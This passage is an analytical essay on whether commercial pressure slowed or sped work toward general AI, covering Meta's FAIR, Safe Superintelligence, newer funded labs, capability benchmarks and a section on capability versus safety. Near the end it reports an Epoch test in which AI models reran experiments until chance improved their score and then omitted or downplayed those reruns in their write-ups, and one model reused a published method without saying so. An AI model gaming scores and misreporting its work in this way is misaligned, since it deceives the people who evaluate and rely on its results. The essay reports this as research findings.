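Meta, the owner of Facebook, had kept its research further from its products than either Google or OpenAI had. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded its laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR's researchers chose many of their own subjects and published freely, and Facebook's advertising revenue paid for all of their work. In some ways, FAIR had the patient funding that other AGI researchers wished for.

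FAIR also produced Meta's first successful language model, Llama, in February 2023. That same month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, formed a separate product group for generative AI, which took over later versions. Many of Llama's original authors left. In April 2025, after FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced that she was leaving, Fortune reported that some insiders thought the laboratory was "dying a slow death". LeCun disagreed at the time and called it a new beginning, in which FAIR would concentrate on long-term research.

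Meta's product group released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed developers. Zuckerberg responded by spending $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hiring its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed the research lab FAIR. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. People at FAIR lost their jobs, although Llama 4's failure was mostly the product group's, while the new team building Meta's next main model was spared. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would make decisions faster.

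LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to start a company. He wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and he said an independent company would be a better place to develop them because many of their uses lay outside Meta's commercial interests. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he called language models a dead end for superintelligence and said that Meta's product group, under pressure from Zuckerberg to move quickly, had ignored FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones.

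LeCun's account supports the complaint about commercial pressure, and the hurry seems to have damaged the product too. But he had been arguing against language models for years while they kept improving, so Zuckerberg had some reason to bet on them. Their dispute, like Tworek's, was partly about science.

Pressure from outside investors is unlikely to explain what happened at Meta. The company was highly profitable and didn't need to raise money to fund its research. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so shareholders couldn't remove him, which gave him much stronger protection than DeepMind's founders ever had. That protection shielded FAIR for about ten years, until Zuckerberg decided he wanted to win the competition in language models.

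Meta had plenty of computing power to carry out that decision. Epoch estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used the equivalent of about a million leading chips at the end of 2025, close to Anthropic's 1.2 million, although neither Meta nor Epoch has published how much went to FAIR. In the summer of 2026 the division released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Platformer described Meta as playing catch-up. Meta was still behind in December 2026, when the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

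## Labs founded to do research without products, 2022 to 2026

Tworek, LeCun and Dean all left large companies to start labs with investors' money. Ilya Sutskever had done the same in 2024 and, unlike most founders, promised that his company would sell nothing until it had reached its final goal.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He took part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and left the company the following May. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe AI system far more capable than people.

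In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product". It promises that product cycles will not distract it, and says its business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

SSI doesn't explain in its statement how it is insulated from commercial pressure. It mentions no limit on investors' profits and no non-profit board, both of which OpenAI had in 2019, and says only that its team, investors and business model are "aligned". Its protection therefore seems to come from having a lot of cash and investors who agreed to wait for revenue, though they still expect a return.

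They also paid a high price. According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. An investor who bought shares at the second price and hopes to make ten times their money needs SSI to be worth $320 billion, or more if it issues new shares. A narrow program that earned $50 million a year would barely affect the value of their stake, so SSI's investors have less reason than Webmind's did to want a spin-off product. They do have a reason to want dramatic evidence that the main project is working.

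In 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta, which showed that having patient investors doesn't stop a richer company from hiring a lab's staff. Sutskever later said that Gross had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" and was the only person at SSI to join Meta.

### Sutskever's case for staying out of the market

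Sutskever explained his reasoning to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He expects another age of research to follow. He told Patel that scaling made everyone do the same thing and that the field now has more companies than ideas. Llion Jones had made much the same complaint a month earlier.

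SSI's research question is why people generalise so much better than AI models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every move. Evolution might explain our good eyesight and balance, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, which our ancestors never did. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which machines could also use. He said he had many opinions about how this might work, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. SSI has no customers, but competition still leads it to keep its ideas secret, so outsiders can't check them.

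Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large labs have less left for research than their budgets suggest. He said that much of their computing serves customers, that they also need salespeople and engineers, and that many of their researchers work on product features. They then divide what remains among many projects, he said.

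This is partly right. Epoch AI's estimate of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2025 excludes the cost of serving customers. If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on computing over three years, it would have had a ninth as much a year. But much of OpenAI's research went toward its next language model. On these figures, SSI could match OpenAI's spending on unconventional ideas if OpenAI gave them no more than 11% of its research computing. The accounts of researchers who couldn't get computing credits make that plausible.

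Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea takes far less computing than building the best system. AlexNet, the image-recognition program he co-wrote in 2012, used two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used no more than 64 for any experiment, which he thought was equivalent to about two chips today. Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 ideas can therefore try them all with little computing, but it may need much more to find out which one works at scale. In the worked example of freedom and direction, adding computing costs made the early stages of research unaffordable, whereas Sutskever argues that those stages can be inexpensive and that the large costs come later.

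When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and "the answer to that question will reveal itself". OpenAI had said something very similar in March 2019, 15 months before it released its first commercial product.

### Two reasons to release something sooner

Patel then asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still liked avoiding what he called the rat race, in which companies competing for customers face difficult trade-offs, but he gave two reasons the plan might change.

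Sutskever's first reason for possibly giving up the straight-shot plan was that the work might take a long time. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. A ten-year venture fund that started in 2024 would have to return its investors' money by about 2034, so most of his range falls after that date. This is a weakness in the plan, because research most needs protection from commercial pressure when it takes longer than expected, and Sutskever said he might give up that protection in that case.

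His second reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching it happen, and that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what is coming. He thought governments and companies would take safety more seriously once they had seen powerful AI. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and he said this might affect SSI's plans. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them.

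If SSI releases something for the second reason, the release won't necessarily divert it from its core problem. That problem includes safety, and helping people prepare could be part of solving it. But investors would welcome the same release for their own reasons, so outsiders would struggle to tell which reason had led to it.

Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes this harder still. He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who could become a programmer or a doctor, rather than to a mind that can already do every job. Such a system would have to work in the world to learn, and he said even the straight-shot plan would involve gradual release. Paid work would then be part of how the system learns, so the product would be on-path almost by definition. SSI could also release an early, limited version and say, with some justification, that this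 was the one product it had always promised.

### Nvidia's investment

On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the lab access to its new Vera Rubin computers, increasing SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI now had to pay for large-scale testing of its research, which Sutskever called "worthy of scaling up".

Nvidia didn't disclose how much it had invested. Bloomberg put the deal at $5 billion, according to the business news site Verdict, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a total of more than $7 billion. Nobody has reported a new valuation. Nvidia and Alphabet had already invested in SSI by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

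Nvidia says it made the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. So SSI had to show its work to a funder, though in private. This is probably a better test than a public demo, because Nvidia employs many people who understand AI research and could ask about the method instead of judging a polished performance. A knowledgeable investor may also accept an experiment where others would want a product.

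Under the deal, SSI will also work with Nvidia on Nvidia's current and future computers, drawing on SSI's ideas about where AI is going. Neither company has said how many people this will involve. SSI has about 50 employees, so five people working on it full time would be a tenth of the company. Some of the work might also make SSI's own experiments run better.

Because Nvidia sells chips, its interests as an investor in SSI differ from those of an ordinary investor. The Israeli newspaper Globes suggested that SSI would probably spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's processors, much as OpenAI spent some of Microsoft's first $1 billion on Microsoft's computers. Nvidia can gain from those sales even if SSI never has a customer, so it may be willing to wait a long time for SSI to earn revenue. It would gain less if Sutskever discovered a learning method that needed only a few chips.

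The new computers will also use up SSI's money faster. Suppose SSI has $6 billion left, was spending $200 million a year on computing, and gets twice as much work per dollar from the new machines. Ten times the computing would then cost $1 billion a year, and the money would last six years. If SSI was spending $500 million a year, the new cost would be $2.5 billion a year, and the money would last less than two and a half years. SSI publishes none of these figures, but a lab that could have survived for decades on its savings may now have only enough money for a few years, because its research went well enough to scale up.

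### The model that was due in August

In the summer of 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model in August. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't say whose it was. The same day, the commentator Andrew Curran shared what he called unverified rumours that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, concluded that together these posts pointed to SSI.

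A day later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, citing unnamed experts, that SSI's model could apparently update its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, while reading a document. That would be the kind of learning Tworek had wanted to work on at OpenAI. SSI did not confirm the claim.

No release came in August, or after further rumours in October. As of November 26, SSI had released no model, product, programming interface, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). SSI had never announced a deadline. The people who raised expectations included two of its investors, who stood to gain if others thought highly of the company.

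Globes also reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. If that is true, SSI's protection from commercial pressure had begun to weaken within about two years, although the pressure had not yet produced anything in public. If it is false, SSI is the clearest case so far of a company taking billions of dollars from investors and keeping them away from its research. FutureSearch's forecasts are educated guesses based on little evidence. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028, a 30% chance that a paper or demonstration will come first, and a 24% chance that the first release will be a model that others can use.

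One would expect SSI to be silent whether it was keeping its promise and making good progress or was stuck. Nvidia's investment is some evidence of progress, but weaker evidence than a published result would be, because Nvidia also had an interest in selling chips.

### Carmack's reason for taking investors' money

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom and a former chief technology officer of the headset maker Oculus, started a much smaller AGI lab, Keen Technologies, two years before SSI was founded. In August 2022 he announced that it had raised $20 million. One of the lead investors was Daniel Gross, later of SSI.

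Carmack could have kept funding the work himself, but he said he took investors' money because knowing it was at stake would give him more discipline and determination. Sutskever, by contrast, wanted protection from outside demands. An investor who shares the founder's goal can serve both aims by asking hard questions every few months without asking for a product. A wealthy founder working alone may have nobody to ask those questions. Lenat's managers at the research consortium demanded only a report or two a year, and Cyc might have benefited from tougher questions.

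Keen has worked on how a system can learn continuously from its own experience. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, joined in 2023. At a conference in 2025, Carmack showed a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and plays it with a real joystick. DeepMind's programs had mastered these games years earlier, but in a simulation that paused while the program chose its next move. The robot has to play on a console that keeps running, handle a delay between deciding and moving, and read the score from the screen, which it can get wrong. Carmack argued that learning systems were still slow to learn such games and tended to forget one when they moved on to another.

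Nobody would buy a robot to play Atari for them, so Keen's work on one wasn't a diversion into products. It could still be a side problem if the difficulties are peculiar to joysticks and cameras, but delays and unreliable rewards are common outside games too. Keen produced this public result with one four-hundredth of the money that SSI has reportedly raised. It is impossible to say whether Carmack would have been less disciplined with his own money.

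### The billion-dollar newcomers

Several better-known researchers raised far more than Carmack in 2026. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, before it had a product. Silver wants to build a system that discovers knowledge through its own experience instead of learning from human writing, much as AlphaZero did with Go. The main difficulty will be finding something to replace the score in a game. A drug company or a factory could supply tasks with measurable results, which might help the research but might also limit the system to tasks that are easy to measure.

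LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict what will happen next in a physical situation. A model that generates video has to predict every detail of a glass falling off a table. LeCun's design predicts only a summary of the scene, such as that the glass will hit the floor and probably break, and ignores details nobody could foresee. When AMI raised $1.03 billion in March, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would not have a product in three months and revenue in six, and said he expected practical uses to take years. But AMI planned to involve companies early, beginning with Nabla, a medical AI business that LeBrun had led. It also intended to publish papers and release code, so other researchers will be able to check its progress, which they can't do with SSI.

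Tworek named his company Core Automation. In January 2026, soon after he left OpenAI, The Information reported that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion to develop a model that would keep learning from experience and need far less data than existing ones. He reportedly had industrial automation in mind as one of its later uses. As a founder, he needed approval from investors instead of a chief scientist, but he could approach more than one investor.

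Dean's Discovery Loop aims to automate research. By early December it had hired 43 people and raised $1.2 billion in a first round led by Radical Ventures, according to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee, whereas Novamente had supported itself with consulting contracts. Goertzel and Voss had spent two decades trying to persuade investors to fund years of general AI research, and in 2026 investors were willing to do so for people who already had famous results.

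Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, combined research with an early product. It raised $2 billion that year and within months released Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models to their own needs. Its researchers could use the same tools, so the product may have supported their work. In 2026 NVIDIA invested in this lab too, and agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin computers. FutureSearch expects SSI to have about a quarter of that in 2028.

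### Five levels of commercial ambition

So many labs raised money before they had products that it became hard to tell which of them meant to run a business. In January 2026 Russell Brandom of the technology news site TechCrunch proposed a half-joking scale in *A new test for AI labs*. It rates how hard a lab is trying to make money, whether or not it succeeds. The scale runs from level 1, whose motto is that true wealth is loving yourself, to level 5, where a lab already earns millions of dollars a day. A level 2 lab has the outline of a plan, a level 3 lab has promising product ideas that it will reveal in time, and a level 4 lab has a detailed plan for making its founders extremely rich.

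Brandom put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 5 and SSI at level 1. He had thought of Thinking Machines as level 4, but several of its leaders had just left and he was close to lowering its rating. The other levels in this table come from applying his definitions to what the founders have said about revenue.

| Lab | Money raised | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | $20 million | 1 |
| SSI | about $8 billion | 1 |
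| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 1 or 2 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 2 |
| Core Automation | $500 million to $1 billion (sought) | 2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in its first round | 4, in doubt |

Brandom attributes much of the quarrelling at AI labs to confusion about which level a lab is on. OpenAI spent years at level 1 and then jumped abruptly to level 5, which upset people who had joined for the research. Meta's early AI laboratory was working at level 2, while the company wanted level 4. On this view, a lab can do good work at any level as long as its staff and investors agree on which level it is. LeBrun's warning to AMI's investors might prevent a quarrel later.

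The scale doesn't measure whether a lab is working on its core problem. A level 1 lab might spend five years on a side problem, and a level 5 lab might sell a product that brings it closer to AGI every month. A lab's level can also change quickly. Brandom pointed out that either of the two reasons Sutskever gave Patel could move SSI up the scale.

### When the next round comes due

These labs raised most of their money in a very hot market, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's research suggests that investors back the riskiest ideas in such markets. In August 2026 there were signs that the market might be cooling. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) noted that there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to list their shares in June. A few weeks later, the headlines were about a public backlash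 against data centres, a fall in Nvidia's share price and a plunge in SpaceX's shares soon after its listing. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion suggests that investors were still willing to fund famous researchers after the summer.

A high valuation could become a burden if investors in the next funding round won't match it. Suppose SSI needs another $5 billion. At a valuation of $32 billion before the new money, the new investors would get about 13.5% of the company. If they thought it was worth only $10 billion, they would get a third, and everyone who had bought at $32 billion would have lost most of their money on paper. That risk would give existing shareholders a strong reason to want a paper, a demonstration or a paying customer before the round began. Sutskever could refuse, but he would then need to find someone else to pay for the computers.

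Nvidia's double role as chip supplier and investor adds to the risk. It has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines, and its ability to invest depends on how many chips it sells to the rest of the industry. If the large AI companies cut their orders, Nvidia would have less to spend just as other investors were becoming cautious, and a lab could have trouble raising money from either.

Keen would probably suffer least in a slump, since its small team and joystick robot cost little and its founder is rich enough to pay for them. SSI has the most cash, so it could wait out a year or two unless the Vera Rubin machines prove very expensive. It could also shrink its experiments or accept a takeover offer from a large company, as DeepMind's founders did in 2014. Sutskever turned down such an offer in 2025. The newer labs had raised about an eighth as much as SSI. LeBrun forecast that practical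 uses would take years, so AMI may well have to raise money again before it has much to sell.

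## Whether commercial money has slowed or speeded general AI

By December 2026 the labs that had put off selling anything had published too little for outsiders to judge their approach. The companies that sell language models have a much longer public record. Some of their critics made claims in 2023 and 2024 that can be checked against that record.

### The predictions of 2023 and 2024

Voss and Jovanović called it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements. They thought the models lacked robust reasoning because they produce text from the probabilities of words occurring together. The models also lack continual learning, since almost all their knowledge comes from training before release, and people couldn't rely on their answers. Voss and Jovanović did expect the models to be useful for teaching general knowledge to a real AGI.

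François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by years. He said its success had led the leading labs to stop sharing their best research and had drawn the whole field toward language models.

Chollet had also published a test called ARC. Each puzzle is new to the system attempting it and requires only the kind of knowledge a four- or five-year-old has. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him whether a language model that scored 80% within a year would show that such models were on track to AGI. Chollet replied that he was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach that score. In an August 2024 talk, described in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed the models' apparent progress in their weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes.

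That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC, using 172 times the basic amount of computing. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

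This was evidence against Chollet's forecast, but it doesn't refute his accusation, because OpenAI could have progressed faster than he expected and still have delayed something better. However, the company he blamed built the first model in its family that could adapt to his new puzzles, which is some evidence against the accusation.

Voss and Jovanović's prediction is harder to judge because they didn't say what would count as a minor enhancement. Training a model to reason at length might be one, or it might be the kind of change they thought was missing. Voss, Goertzel and LeCun have not changed their views, and in 2026 all three were still working on alternatives.

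### What the models could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026), written by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives these approximate figures:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
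| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The steps for 2024 and 2025 are each about tenfold, but they weren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the 2024 step fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the models probably improved more in 2025 than in 2024.

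The latest figures are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes AI's growing role in mathematicians' publications.

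Results are less impressive on the work that companies do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for November, when its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

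The gap is widest when a company needs an agent to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a projection based on benchmark scores. According to the projection, the best models should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the real figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The comparison may be too harsh, since some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible. But an agent can finish nearly half of the tasks that would take a person three hours and still fail one in five of those that would take 12 minutes.

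These systems fall short of a competent employee, but they are far more general than anything Webmind or Cycorp sold. The same models write software, run experiments and work on mathematics. The companies that developed them were under heavy pressure to sell.

### Money, users and coding tools

The simplest argument that commercial money has speeded general AI is that nobody else would have paid for the work. OpenAI received about $135 million in donations as a non-profit, which would have covered less than six days of its research computing in 2025. Across the industry, the amount of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

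Commerce has also helped by accident. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) recounts that researchers proposed many of the main ideas behind modern neural networks between the 1950s and the 1980s but lacked the hardware to use them at scale. The graphics chips that solved this problem had been developed for video games. Millions of people who wanted better games paid for these chips, which no AI laboratory could have ordered in the 1980s.

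Another argument is that users find faults that benchmarks miss. In OpenAI's internal data, its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, which supports this. But these users were OpenAI's own staff, so a laboratory with no customers could have learned the same thing by giving its models real work. Customers bring a greater variety of tasks, but they report the faults that matter to them, which may not be the ones that keep the model from general intelligence.

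The evidence is better for coding tools, which companies sell to programmers and also use in their own research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

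The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR also ran a small experiment with random assignment, which is better for showing cause and effect. It gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a script's speed is unusually easy to measure.

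A laboratory with no customers would probably have built coding tools too, because its researchers write code all day. But sales provide the money to use such tools heavily. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, the $20 million that Carmack raised for Keen would cover one researcher's bills for about 870 days.

### Can the models invent a method?

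Doing known kinds of work faster may not help if general intelligence needs a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether models can supply one. Epoch chose a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method of their own that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the paper, and neither had internet access.

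On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain in the human paper. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as having no other purpose. Its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

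Two newer models didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Carrying out a known idea was evidently still difficult, as was thinking of a new one.

The test covers only one paper and sets a high standard, because that paper was a success and many human researchers given the same budget would have come up with nothing as good. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have done far worse a year earlier.

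*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The pattern may come from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Opus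 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Even researchers without customers like to train AI on checkable tasks because the scores are clear, as DeepMind's years of work on games showed. Companies have another reason to improve the skills that are already easiest to train, because customers pay well for working code.

Continual learning is the requirement on Voss and Jovanović's list that has changed least. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the latest ARC test when it could reread stored notes, but this left the model's own knowledge unchanged. Rumours that SSI had solved the problem were still unconfirmed in late November. Commercial labs may be able to work around the problem with notes instead of solving it. If notes aren't enough, the critics will have been right about a gap that OpenAI was reluctant to give Tworek the resources to work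 on.

### Is company research narrower?

Chollet's complaint that OpenAI drew everyone toward one approach is partly a claim about the variety of research, which can be measured. Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million papers posted to an online archive up to August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, then scored diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

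Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on two of the three measures, then levelled off from 2017. Because a larger collection tends to cover more topics, Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors to samples of 1,000 without them, all published after 2015. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and hardware for neural networks, while universities wrote more about medicine, law, ethics and some methods outside the mainstream.

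A further analysis of 188 organisations gives much weaker evidence. Companies were clearly less diverse in only five of its 18 regressions, which also allowed for how much each organisation published. Nine of the 18 also gave each organisation its own baseline, which is hard to separate from whether it is a company. The difference was clear in two of the other nine. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The universities' narrowness could be explained by close ties to companies, fashion, or the tendency of leading departments to hire people who work on the same things.

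The dates weaken the case against OpenAI in particular. Diversity stopped growing in 2017, three years before OpenAI sold anything and five before ChatGPT. The study can't show whether ChatGPT narrowed research further, because its data end in August 2020. It also measures only the range of topics, which may be narrow because researchers have found something that works. The fall in research on symbolic methods looks like a loss to people who think general intelligence needs them, but looks sensible to people discouraged by Cyc, a long-running symbolic AI project.

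The economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, whom Klinger and colleagues cite, have suggested why competition might narrow research too far. In their model, firms race toward discoveries that pay soon and neglect lines of research that would be worth more in the long run. Each firm's choice is sensible, because a rival would collect much of the benefit of its longer-term research. This would support Chollet if the neglected lines include a better route to AGI, but the model can't show which lines are neglected.

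### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody can observe whether commerce delayed AGI. That would require seeing the same money spent by people with no commercial aims, but most of it came from investors and customers who wanted products. The two sides imagine different alternatives. Chollet's complaint makes most sense if the researchers and computers would have been there anyway, working on more varied ideas. The defence assumes that without products most of the money would have gone elsewhere.

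The effect of commercial money depends heavily on how much a non-profit lab could have raised instead. Suppose a non-profit lab has $100 million a year and spends 80% of it on its core problem, while a commercial lab has $10 billion and spends only 5% on the same problem. Although the commercial lab is far less focused, it spends $500 million on the problem and the non-profit spends $80 million. If the non-profit also had $10 billion, it would spend $8 billion on the problem, and the commercial lab would look very wasteful by comparison.

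Research spending may also be the wrong measure. If progress depends on a few people with unusual ideas, a company that hires them to improve a chatbot could slow progress more than its research budget speeds it up. Secrecy also slows progress in a way that budgets don't measure. Chollet was right that the leading labs became less open, and Google's delays in publishing its own papers are a clear example. But if Google holds back for six months an idea that its rivals would have used at once, it delays them by at most about six months, so it would take many such delays to set the field back by years.

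Comparing OpenAI with projects whose funders were willing to wait for results, such as Cyc, Meta's FAIR and SSI, is a poor way to judge the effect of commercial money, because the projects also differ in their ideas, people and period.

### Capability and safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI all say they exist to make advanced AI safe or beneficial as well as to build it. Developing more capable models faster achieves only part of that purpose, and may make the rest harder by leaving less time for it.

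OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI capabilities and safety can advance together, because an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose the company's research priorities and decide whether to release a system.

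But the help may be uneven. Making a script run faster is a well-defined task, and Fable 5 was very good at it. Safety work such as designing a useful test of a dangerous ability takes the kind of judgement that METR found lacking. Suppose that capability research and safety research each had ten years of work left at the old pace. If AI made capability research twice as fast and safety research a fifth faster, capability research would be finished in 5 years and safety research in about 8.3. A lab could then be more productive in both and still have a powerful system more than three years before it knew how to make it safe.

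Commercial incentives may widen that gap. A customer will notice if a model can't write code, but may never learn that it has a rare tendency to deceive. Some safety work does sell, because a business won't give an agent access to its accounts unless it can trust the agent. The models that hid their reruns from Epoch would also be a problem for a paying customer. Companies have less reason to pay for work on dangers that would mainly affect other people, or that would appear only in much more capable systems.

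Companies may also be reluctant to publish bad news about their own products. Klinger and colleagues describe how Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, a dispute that ended with the dismissal of two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. The company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it protects Anthropic's business and may also slow a dangerous race, but the public then has to take on trust much of the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

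## Rules and legal structures meant to protect research

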